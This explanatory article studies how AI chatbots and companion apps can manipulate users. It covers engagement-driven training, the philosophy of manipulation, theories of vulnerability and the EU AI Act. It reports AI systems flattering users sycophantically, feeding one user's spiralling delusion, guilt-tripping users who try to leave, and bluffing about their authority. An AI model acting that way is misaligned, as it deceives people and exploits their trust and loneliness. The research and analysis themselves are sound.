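# Psychological vulnerabilities to manipulation by AI systems: persuasion, flattery, habit and attachment

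## How AI products influence the people who use them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, and the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. People ask chatbots for facts, talk to them about their marriages and have them draft letters, and the replies affect what people believe, buy and do. Most of this influence is ordinary. A reply that gives good reasons for seeing a doctor can change someone's mind much as a sensible friend would. Some of it may be manipulation, which influences people by bypassing or impairing their judgement. Psychologists and computer scientists study the tendencies that leave people open to manipulation, including misplaced trust, the wish to be agreed with, habit and loneliness.

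OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users in August 2026. By November, Adam Fry of OpenAI told the newsletter Big Technology (2026) that it had 1.2 billion a week. Independent figures for the United States come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and adults under 50 were twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%). A Pew chart from the same survey, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, shows that 24% used chatbots daily, including 4% who used them "almost constantly".

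An Elon University poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) gives a higher figure, with 65% of US adults having used a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, in a single week of May 2026. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The wording of the questions might explain it, because six in ten of Pew's respondents read the AI summaries above search results, and some of them may not think of that as using a chatbot.

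People use chatbots mostly for practical purposes. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 42% of adults use them to look for information, 38% of employed adults use them at work, 20% ask for medical advice, 10% seek emotional support and 4% want companionship. The figures for emotional support and companionship depend heavily on which questions are asked. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) counted 27% of adult internet users as having significant social or emotional interactions with AI, a category that includes confiding, asking for advice on important life issues and role-play. A third of that group considered the AI a friend.

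### Four kinds of product

People usually come to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude with a task and leave when it is done. Companies that make companion apps sell a relationship with a chatbot, presented as a friend, partner or confidant. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five of the most popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Users can shape a character's looks, age and life story to varying degrees. The characters claim a bond with the user very soon after the first exchange, and some apps send unprompted messages when the user has been away.

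People use companion and general-purpose chatbots in more similar ways than the marketing suggests. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, defines the two separately but concludes that the distinction is of little use for policy, because people bring their troubles to both. Elon University's survey results fit that view, since the survey was about general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot.

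Recommendation feeds, such as the images on Pinterest or the videos on TikTok, influence people through the choice and order of what they show, not through conversation. Software picks each item based on what the user and others have looked at before. Feeds matter here because researchers studied habit and compulsive use on social media well before chatbots were common.

AI agents, the newest of the four, carry out tasks such as searching, booking or editing files, often with nobody watching each step. OpenAI released Dots, an agent that runs all the time, to paying users worldwide in December 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Users of an agent may read no argument, only a finished result or a request for permission, so the risk shifts towards approving things without checking them.

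### Training on human approval

Companies build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, they train a large language model, a statistical system that predicts the next piece of text, on an enormous collection of books and web pages. In the second, human raters read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The company fits another model, the reward model, to many of these choices, then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

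The reward model gives each reply a number, $r$. Under the most common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater picks reply A over reply B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A rater is equally likely to choose either of two responses with equal scores, and has about a 73% chance of choosing a response that leads by one point. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It doesn't take into account the raters' reasons or anything that happened to a user afterwards.

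*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company states that it optimised these models directly for engagement, which is how often and how long people use a product, measured in time, messages or return visits. Meta's raters ranked replies by how engaging they were. Smaller models estimated from real users' behaviour whether a person would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs up, and Meta used those estimates to help choose replies for training. During reinforcement learning, each step held the earlier conversation fixed and improved only the final reply.

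People judge an AI's reply before they see its consequences, so they may approve of one that doesn't serve their long-term interest. Someone who describes a quarrel and is told they were right will probably like the reply, whether or not it helps them make peace. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve users' well-being, argues that ratings from a single session systematically favour agreement, validation and face-saving language. The resulting tendency of an AI to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice is called sycophancy. The paper describes a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat grew over days into an all-consuming story, and the assistant fed the sense of progress and urgency while the user's sleep and eating deteriorated. One case can't establish that the training caused this, but it shows how a series of pleasing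 replies might together harm the person.

Even when a company wants only engagement, a model's scores can improve while people use it less. When Meta compared the twelfth version of its model with the previous one, the reward model favoured the new replies 70.7% of the time on samples of user traffic, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. But with real users, a measure of how much people used the chats fell by 2.9%. Training had produced replies that the reward model scored highly but people didn't much like. Meta caught the problem because it was measuring engagement. That measure would not have revealed harm to users' sleep or friendships, and might even have risen with it.

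### What engagement is worth

Companies have a financial reason to want engagement, but the reason depends on how they make money. Those that sell advertising can show more of it during a longer visit, and those that sell in-app purchases need opportunities to offer them. A flat subscription brings in the same amount whether the subscriber writes ten messages or a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses. A company that sells subscriptions therefore needs users to care enough about the product to renew each month.

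*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes a group of companion apps that earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, with revenue tied directly to engagement. Rauh and colleagues recorded that HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever the user opens a chat. They also recorded that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for the first visit of each day, and that Linky puts its daily reward on the page that sells subscriptions. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on dialogue, which the study treats as one way platforms are learning to charge for the interaction itself.

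For general assistants, the balance between subscription and advertising income is still changing. According to Faisal, ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or roughly one in twelve weekly users, so most users pay nothing. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that when people chose between a free service, a subscription and a version with advertising, the advertising version appealed as a compromise. If people choose the same way in the market, more chatbots may come to depend on users' attention for income.

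Engagement is not in itself a sign of manipulation, because people also return to products that work. While Meta's engagement figures rose, the rate at which its characters followed their instructions rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, so some of the extra use may reflect a better product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This could reflect growing skill or habit, and message counts can't distinguish between them.

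Some companies aim further ahead than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), on Pinterest's feed, estimates "long-term user value" from saves, downloads, screenshots, deeper sessions and return visits. The method also rewards items that draw people into subjects outside their established interests. This is probably a healthier target, but the company still infers "value" from how people use Pinterest, without asking them whether their time was well spent.

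### Who chose the tactic

When an AI product pushes someone in a bad direction, the influence can come from three sources. The simplest is a person who misuses the technology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that criminals use AI to produce material for scams, fraud and blackmail, and that individual cases are well documented but systematic data on how common they are remain scarce. In these cases the AI is a tool for a person's harmful aim, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

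The influence may come from the company itself. Linky shows its daily reward on the subscription page, presumably by design. Researchers call such a feature a dark pattern when it steers users, against their own intentions, towards what benefits the company.

A model can also learn a tactic that nobody chose. RLHF reinforces whatever correlates with raters' approval, including things they never meant to reward. Meta's engineers monitored reply length, emoji and stock phrases such as "I feel like", because these might happen to correlate with higher scores and training would then make them more common. Extra emoji are harmless, but a model could learn in the same way to flatter users or hint at hurt feelings when they want to leave.

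It is often hard to tell from outside whether a company designed a tactic or its model learned it. Rauh and colleagues noted 171 instances in which the five apps presented a character as human-like, for example as having emotions or a past. They traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text or images that the model generated, and couldn't settle the other 20. Even the 84 may not all be learned, since the company may have instructed the model to talk that way. The difference matters because a company can remove a button it designed, but has to discover a learned habit before it can train it away. Neither step stops a fraudster who is using somebody else's model.

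### How researchers measure influence

Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence about cause. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, then give one group the treatment (such as a conversation with a persuasive chatbot) and the control group something neutral or the existing version. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so a difference larger than chance would produce is caused by the treatment. Companies constantly run such trials, which they call A/B tests. Meta typically sent 10% of its traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one and compared the two for a week.

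Surveys are cheaper and reach people in their ordinary lives, but they usually show only a correlation, meaning that two things occur together. If lonely people use companion apps more, the apps may have made them lonelier, they may have turned to the apps because they were lonely, or something else, such as a bereavement, may have caused both. JCOTS concludes that most of the evidence linking chatbots to emotional harm is correlational. Surveys also depend on what people notice about themselves. In Rainie and Anderson's poll, 22% of users said they had felt manipulated, but people may not notice when manipulation succeeds, and they might feel manipulated by a reply that was blunt and honest.

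Results come in several units that are easy to confuse. Meta's best result for how regularly people used its characters was an 8.8% rise relative to the control group. If the average person in that group had been active on 20% of days, the new model would have raised the figure to about 21.8%. The difference between those two percentages is a gain of 1.8 percentage points.

Many studies report an odds ratio instead. Suppose 40 of 100 people who get advice from an AI choose the worse of two products, compared with 20 of 100 in the control group. The effect is 20 percentage points. The odds of choosing the worse product are 40 to 60 (0.67) in the first group and 20 to 80 (0.25) in the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. People in the first group were only twice as likely to choose the worse product, so reading the odds ratio as "2.7 times as likely"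 exaggerates the effect. When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two probabilities.

Researchers measured these effects in specific models and products, many of which companies have since replaced. Meta's published trials end in April 2025, and Rauh and colleagues describe their five apps as they were in November 2025. A newer model may argue better or flatter less, so older results are evidence that an effect can occur but only a rough guide to its current size.

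## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A randomised trial can show that a chatbot changed people's minds, but whether it manipulated them depends on how it did so. Rational persuasion gives people reasons and evidence they can examine, whereas manipulation bypasses or impairs their judgement. Philosophers disagree about when an influence does the latter, and a researcher who wants to count a chatbot's manipulative messages has to settle that question first.

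### Coercion, deception and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a manager at a car dealership who wants the sales team to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so longer hours would bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is doing and can say no. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she coerces them by leaving them no acceptable alternative. Coerced people still understand their situation and decide for themselves to give in, whereas manipulation interferes with that understanding.

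Deception means causing a false belief. If a manager threatens to sack someone but has no power to do so, her threat is deceptive. Susser and colleagues count nearly all deception as manipulation, but they think people can also manipulate without it. For example, someone losing an argument with a partner might say nothing false but try to wear them down by bringing up an unrelated matter that the partner still feels guilty about.

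The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the term "nudge" for a change in how options are presented that doesn't remove any of them or change their cost much. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level is nudging its customers. Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative when it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By that test, a nutrition label is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the harder example of a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate because patients are then more likely to agree to the operation.

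Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to phrase it one way or the other, just as a chatbot listing options has to put one first. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a job candidate who deliberately bumps a rival off the train on the way to the interview.

### Three accounts of manipulation

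The most influential account in writing about technology treats manipulation as hidden influence. Susser and colleagues' *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines online manipulation as using digital tools to covertly steer someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Their paper *Online Manipulation* adds that the influence must be hidden on purpose, and it treats exploiting weaknesses and targeting individuals as means to that end that are not strictly necessary.

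An influence can be open even if people don't understand exactly how it works. Smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping smokers would switch to drinking, the influence would be hidden, because what smokers reasonably assume about the pictures' purpose would be false.

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is often done openly. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who dislikes his daughter's plan to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues reply that people who know they are being guilt-tripped still make their own decisions, even if they act for bad reasons.

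Klenk also objects that, if manipulation must be hidden, a sneaky salesman stops being a manipulator whenever a customer sees through him. That seems to put the responsibility on the customer. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this by focusing on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they work on a given customer.

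Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Noggle judges this by the manipulator's own standards, so someone who spreads panic about an imaginary danger they sincerely believe in isn't manipulating anyone. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which that person may well be manipulating others.

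This account has trouble explaining pressure. A parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a phone may simply be worn down, without any false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle extended the theory in 2025, arguing that manipulation works by inducing a mistake and that people who give in to nagging make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement. The encyclopedia leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works that way.

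Klenk's own account concerns how the manipulator chooses a method. A manipulator, M, acts manipulatively towards a person, S, if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something, *b*, by means of a method, *m*; and
- M disregards whether *m* reveals to S any reasons there may be for *b*.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, meaning influence chosen for its effect without concern for whether it shows people good reasons to act. The meditation app Headspace's reminders aren't manipulative if its designers chose them to show people why a pause might do them good, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway because reminders increase engagement. The definition is very broad, and Klenk admits that it covers a great deal of ordinary selling. That breadth is tolerable only because Klenk doesn't treat manipulation as wrong by definition.

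### Four test cases

The three accounts give different answers about things that AI products do.

| Case | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty mental state (Noggle) | Careless influence (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion app openly pleads with a user to stay | No, unless the motive is hidden | Yes, if the guilt is misplaced | Yes |
| A chatbot gives only true facts, all on one side | Yes, if the slant is deliberate and hidden | Yes, if it is meant to distort the picture | Often no |
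| A model flatters because training rewarded flattery | No | No, for lack of intention | Not by the model, perhaps by the developer |
| An emotional appeal points to a real danger | No, if it is open | No, if the fear is proportionate | Depends on why the sender chose it |

Suppose a user says goodnight to a companion app, and the character replies that it will be lonely and begs them not to go. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* studied farewells of this kind. The plea itself is obvious to the user. Susser and colleagues could say that the company's commercial motive is hidden, but that covers only users who don't suspect it. On their account, someone who knows exactly why the app pleads and still feels too guilty to close it isn't manipulated, which seems wrong. Noggle's account handles this case better, because guilt towards the character is misplaced if it has no feelings to hurt.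 Klenk's account does too, provided the company uses the plea because it works and doesn't care whether it gives anyone a reason to stay.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to lease or buy a car and gets six accurate points, all in favour of leasing, because the company running it earns a commission on leases. Hidden influence explains this case well, because someone asking for advice would assume that the chatbot had considered both sides. The same reply would give someone who asked for the case for leasing what they wanted. Noggle's account also works, since the reply directs attention to half of what matters. His account is less convincing if the company sincerely believes that leasing is better for this customer, because the company then isn't trying to cause a belief it considers faulty.

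Klenk's definition handles this case worst because it considers only whether the method reveals reasons *for* what the manipulator wants. A company that took great care to find genuine reasons for leasing would not count as manipulative, no matter how many reasons against leasing the chatbot left out.

The flattering model is a problem for all three accounts. A user shows it a weak business plan, and it replies that the plan is brilliant. Nobody told the model to flatter, but raters liked flattering replies and training made them more common. The user now has the kind of false belief that Noggle describes. But Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, points out that Noggle defines manipulative acts as intentional, and Susser and colleagues exclude influence that is hidden by accident. Klenk's account can at least apply to the developer, if the developer wanted approval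 and didn't care how the model got it.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty by defining manipulative *outputs*. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, prefer or do, works by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade people's decision-making. All three conditions concern the text and its probable effect, so the flattering reply can count as manipulative regardless of what produced it.

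In the last case, a man tells a chatbot that he has chest pain and will sleep it off, and it replies with a vivid description of what a heart attack could do to him and his family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that similar appeals, graphic warnings about texting while driving, aren't obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them. Anyone who equates manipulation with non-rational influence would still have to condemn the chatbot's reply. On Noggle's account, the reply isn't manipulative because the fear suits the danger and turns the man's attention to what matters, whereas the same speech about a stubbed toe would be manipulative. For Susser and colleagues, the reply isn't manipulative because it appeals to his fear openly.

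On Klenk's account, whether the company is manipulating the man depends on why it chose the chatbot's frightening replies. It would be manipulation if the company chose them because frightened users keep writing, but not if it chose them to make him see the danger. That is a fair way to judge companies, but it is little use to a researcher who has only the transcript. Noggle's ideals are the most practical of the three for studying the effect on users, provided they are applied objectively and without requiring intention. Researchers can often check whether a belief is true or a fear is out of proportion.

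### Whether manipulation needs an intention

The flattering model invites a general argument that AI systems can't manipulate anyone:

1. Manipulation requires an intention to influence someone in a manipulative way.
2. An AI system has no intentions.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot manipulate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't establish that the *user* wasn't manipulated. A forged letter has no intentions either, and people can still use one to manipulate. The argument would also need the premise that no person with the relevant intention was behind the influence.

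There is often a human intention behind an AI system's influence. A company that trains a character for engagement intends people to stay, even if nobody there chose to use guilt to keep them. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on how specific the intention has to be. The philosopher Marcia Baron, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, requires only the aim of getting someone to do something and recklessness about the means. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) counts an outcome as intentional if developers structured the algorithm to cause it. The case for intention is weaker when a developer wanted honest answers, tested for flattery and tried to train it out.

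The claim that manipulation requires intention is also open to doubt. The encyclopedia recounts Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem meant to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. But Joan has a mind and perhaps unconscious motives, so the example doesn't show that manipulation can happen without any aim.

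An algorithm that tests notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour could end up using influences that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers call these influences manipulation, while others prefer "manipulation-like". *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the hidden-influence definition but still allows that manipulation may emerge from training that rewards agreeable replies, without any malicious instruction.

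If the definition of manipulation doesn't require intention, it might include accidental influences, such as gloomy weather clouding someone's judgement. Flattery by a trained model isn't accidental in this way. Training makes it more common *because of* its effect on people, which is a good reason to treat it as manipulation without supposing that the model has a mind.

AI systems can have intentions under the definition used in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, which comes from Ward and colleagues and doesn't require consciousness. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. If a model would stop flattering a user once the user's approval was certain, then it was flattering to win approval. One difficulty in running this test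 on a real model is that researchers have to find a situation that the model treats as a guarantee.

*CogManip* (2026) compares the thoughts that a model writes before answering with what it then tells the user. For instance, it labels a reply "bluffing" if the thoughts express uncertainty or acknowledge a lack of authority but the reply exaggerates the model's control or some outside threat. Such a mismatch is useful evidence, but written thoughts may not reveal everything that shaped a reply, and a model that had simply learned to flatter might write nothing suspicious.

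For a user deciding whether to invest in the weak business plan, it makes little difference which of these views is right, because the praise distorts their judgement either way. Intention matters more for deciding who is to blame and what they should change.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which is any damage that results from the decision. Honest persuasion can lead to outcome harm without process harm. For example, good arguments might convince someone to cook a child a nutritious meal when they have no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

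Manipulation can also leave people better off. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone plans an evening of drinking even though they agree that they shouldn't. Their friends, knowing that the person worries about their weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person stays sober, as they thought they should, but doesn't know that their friends engineered the decision.

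Not everyone agrees that manipulation is a harm. Susser and colleagues believe it is, because people want to make their own choices even when somebody else would choose better. But the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people still make choices, and that courtship would hardly be possible without some manipulation. A common middle position is that manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

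Some definitions require a bad or unequal outcome as well as a bad process. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) defines AI manipulation as influence that is deliberately designed to bypass reasoning and that produces an "asymmetry of outcomes" between the target and whoever is using the AI. If that means the target must lose out, the definition excludes the friends' scheme, as well as a hidden sales tactic aimed at someone who would have bought the same thing at the same price anyway. Either way, it excludes flattery that nobody designed.

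*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) identifies two problems with rules based on outcomes, such as Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and small losses to individuals may add up across a society. Pre-release tests with such a high threshold would miss most of what they are meant to catch, though the threshold may be sensible in a law that bans products.

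### A catalogue of tactics

El-Sayed and colleagues also list ways a model can persuade, drawing on a literature review and workshops with academics. They group these into six mechanisms and don't claim that the list is complete.

| Mechanism | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, politeness, mirroring the user, claiming shared interests |
| Anthropomorphism (attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to a machine) | Saying "I", having a human name, simulating emotion |
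| Personalisation | Remembering details, adapting to the user's views, mood or personality |
| Deception and lack of transparency | False expertise, misrepresenting identity, believable falsehoods |
| Manipulative strategies | Fearmongering, threats, peer pressure, gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) |
| Altering the choice environment | Defaults, cherry-picking, anchoring (giving a figure that pulls later estimates towards it) |

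Many persuasive techniques are not manipulative in themselves. El-Sayed and colleagues see little process harm (harm from the way someone is persuaded, rather than from the outcome) in personalisation, since a good argument for taking a break from work should mention that the person has burned out before. But knowing about a person would also help a model frighten someone prone to anxiety. They see more risk in rapport, because a model that appears to care about the user may give a false impression of having feelings.

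The catalogue lists what researchers should look for, but they still have to interpret what they find. Someone labelling transcripts by tone could mark the warning about chest pain as fearmongering, and might see nothing wrong with the six true facts about leasing.

In Google DeepMind's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues use the frequency of manipulative cues and changes in belief and behaviour as proxies for process harm and outcome harm, respectively. Neither measure shows how many people were manipulated, since some participants may notice a cue and ignore it, and others may change their minds because the model gave them a good reason. To show that manipulation occurred, a study would also need evidence that the cues caused the change.

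## What makes a person vulnerable

A vulnerability is a trait or circumstance that makes an attempt to influence someone more likely to succeed or to harm them. Some researchers and lawmakers attribute vulnerability to the groups people belong to, and others to what a person is going through at the time. A third view is that everyone is vulnerable to a product that has enough information about its users to find a weakness in any of them.

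*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chatbots that talk as if they care, gives the example of a user who is 78, lives alone, manages heart failure and is grieving for her spouse. Each view of vulnerability identifies something different about her that makes her vulnerable.

### Membership of a group

Most protective rules start from a list of groups considered vulnerable. EU consumer law normally asks how a sales practice would affect an "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and observant. It makes an exception for groups that are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Rules for chatbots most often single out children and older people, and sometimes people with a diagnosed mental disorder.

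The main advantage of a list is that a company can act on it before the first message. Xu and colleagues oppose relying on lists, but they accept that children need one. A thirteen-year-old who chats happily with a companion character every evening may never show distress, and no single conversation would reveal a problem, even as thousands of them shape what the child expects from a relationship.

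Lists of vulnerable groups work less well for adults. There is a good case for adding bereaved people, then carers, then refugees, and no obvious place to stop. People also belong to several groups at once. If the rules for older people, the chronically ill and the isolated conflict, a company might apply the strictest, and the users with the most troubles would then get the most restricted product. Classifying people at sign-up also goes out of date, because someone who was fine in January may be divorced or seriously ill by March.

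Labeling people as vulnerable can also harm them. A company that has classed someone as fragile has a reason to override what she says she needs, and others may treat her differently too. Xu and colleagues take this objection partly from medical research ethics, where critics argued that lists of vulnerable groups restricted people who needed no protection and overlooked people who did.

Xu and colleagues say that the users most at risk often don't belong to any listed vulnerable group. They give no figures, but arithmetic makes the claim plausible. Suppose 5,000 of an app's 100,000 users belong to a listed group, and 4% of them come to harm, compared with 1% of everyone else. Then 200 people in the group and 950 outside it are harmed, so even a rule that fully protected the group would prevent less than a fifth of the cases.

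### A passing situation

The philosopher Florencia Luna proposed describing people's vulnerability in layers instead of labelling them vulnerable. On this view, a person is vulnerable to something, in relation to someone, under certain conditions. The 78-year-old's heart failure matters if she asks a chatbot about her tablets, and her grief matters if a companion app offers her company at night. Layers can also disappear, for instance when neighbours start to visit. *Vulnerability in practice* describes two later additions to Luna's account: outside conditions that trigger a vulnerability, and layers that cause other layers. Losing a job might trigger debt, which might lead to isolation.

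Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds (2012) sort vulnerabilities by source in *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*. Inherent vulnerabilities, such as the need for other people, come with being human, while situational ones come from circumstances such as poverty or bereavement. They call a vulnerability pathogenic when a response meant to help creates it or makes it worse. A companion app would do this if it soothed someone so well that they stopped seeing the friends who might have ended their loneliness.

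Xu and colleagues apply these ideas to chatbots by describing five situations. One conversation can involve several of them.

| Situation | What is at risk | How a caring reply can do harm | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Life, health or safety | Comfort delays the search for help | Injury, acute symptoms, talk of self-harm |
| Emotional | The ability to regulate emotion | Small errors of tone deepen distress | Rumination, repeated requests for reassurance |
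| Cognitive | The ability to judge what is true | Agreement seems like confirmation | Asking the chatbot to confirm a suspicion |
| Autonomy | The ability to make one's own decisions | The chatbot steers choices or takes them over | Handing over important decisions |
| Relational | Emotional investment in the chatbot | The chatbot displaces other people | Distress when it is unavailable |

They object only to rules triggered by group membership alone. Being a child still raises the level of protection from the start, and what happens in the conversation can raise it further. They also want the chatbot to infer no more than it needs for its reply and to let each assessment expire, since a stored note that a user is "emotionally vulnerable" would be another label.

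Xu and colleagues acknowledge that current systems can't reliably do all this. *Enriching the concept of vulnerability in research ethics* finds a similar gap in medical research, where scholars agree on moving away from categories but not on what to do in practice. The signs in the table are also very common. Plenty of people ask for reassurance twice, and Xu and colleagues call relational vulnerability nearly universal among long-term users of such systems. A chatbot that can recognise grief in order to respond gently could also use that grief to sell something.

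### A condition of every user

*Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (Helberger, Sax and colleagues, 2022) describes digital vulnerability as a "universal state of defencelessness and susceptibility" to imbalances of power between companies and consumers. A shop's layout is the same for everyone and changes slowly, but an app can record what each person does, test several versions of itself at once and show each user whichever works best on them. The company may build a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which kinds of influence work on a particular person. One user might respond to news of what friends have bought, another to a brightly coloured button.

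This view stigmatises nobody and turns attention to the product. If a company can search for whatever weakens a customer's judgement, it is proper to regulate the search itself, even before anyone is harmed. The OECD's *Consumer Vulnerability in the Digital Age* (2023) likewise concluded that most, if not all, consumers may be vulnerable online.

Cole objects that a concept this broad hides the needs of particular groups. If everyone is vulnerable, a regulator with a limited budget has no reason to help the grieving 78-year-old before a healthy software engineer. Helberger and colleagues answer that everyone has biases somebody could exploit, but people differ in how likely that is to happen and in what they can do about it. This is a fair answer, but the universal view still can't settle who is most at risk. The universal view also depends on how much profiles add to persuasion, and Akbulut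 and colleagues note that experiments on tailored messages have produced conflicting results.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

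According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a technique can be manipulative even if people notice it, provided they can't resist it, and even if nobody intended the manipulation. Philosophers disagree about both points. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques through training on human feedback. It exempts incidental behaviour if the company took suitable precautions.

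Under 5(1)(b), nobody has to show that the technique impaired the person's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission reasons that children and other vulnerable people already have less of that ability, the kind of assumption that critics of group labels dislike. The list is also narrow. Over-indebtedness and temporary unemployment may count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness does not, because anyone can be lonely. The Commission doesn't mention grief here, but the same reasoning seems to exclude it. An app that exploited the 78-year-old's failing memory could therefore fall under 5(1)(b), while one that exploited her bereavement would probably be judged by the stricter test for manipulative techniques.

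Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission's examples include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially contributes to suicidal behaviour. The ban doesn't cover a companion app whose human-like design only makes people more engaged, as long as neither serious harm nor unhealthy dependency is likely.

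The threshold leaves out much everyday manipulation, such as a guilt-inducing farewell that keeps someone up for another half hour or persuades them to pay for another month. It probably leaves out such harms even when they are widespread, because the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be material and significant. The Commission argues for a narrow reading partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

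Consumer law has no such threshold. A misleading or aggressive practice can be unlawful if it is likely to change what the average consumer decides to buy, however little they lose. This rule can cover the extra month's subscription, but it can cover the lost sleep only if staying in the chat counts as a commercial decision.

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would partly shift consumer law from defining vulnerability by group to defining it by situation. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a consumer could count as vulnerable because of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair their judgement. A recent bereavement might well qualify. But the proposal's ban on harmful personalised pricing would protect vulnerable adults only when the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that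 they are vulnerable, and traders wouldn't have to collect data to find out. This protects privacy but lets a company claim it didn't know a customer was vulnerable. The European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

### Telling vulnerability from prior trouble

Whichever view is right, a study has to separate people whom the AI affects more from people who were worse off anyway. Statisticians do this with an interaction term:

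$$\text{outcome} = a + b(\text{AI}) + c(\text{trait}) + d(\text{AI} \times \text{trait})$$

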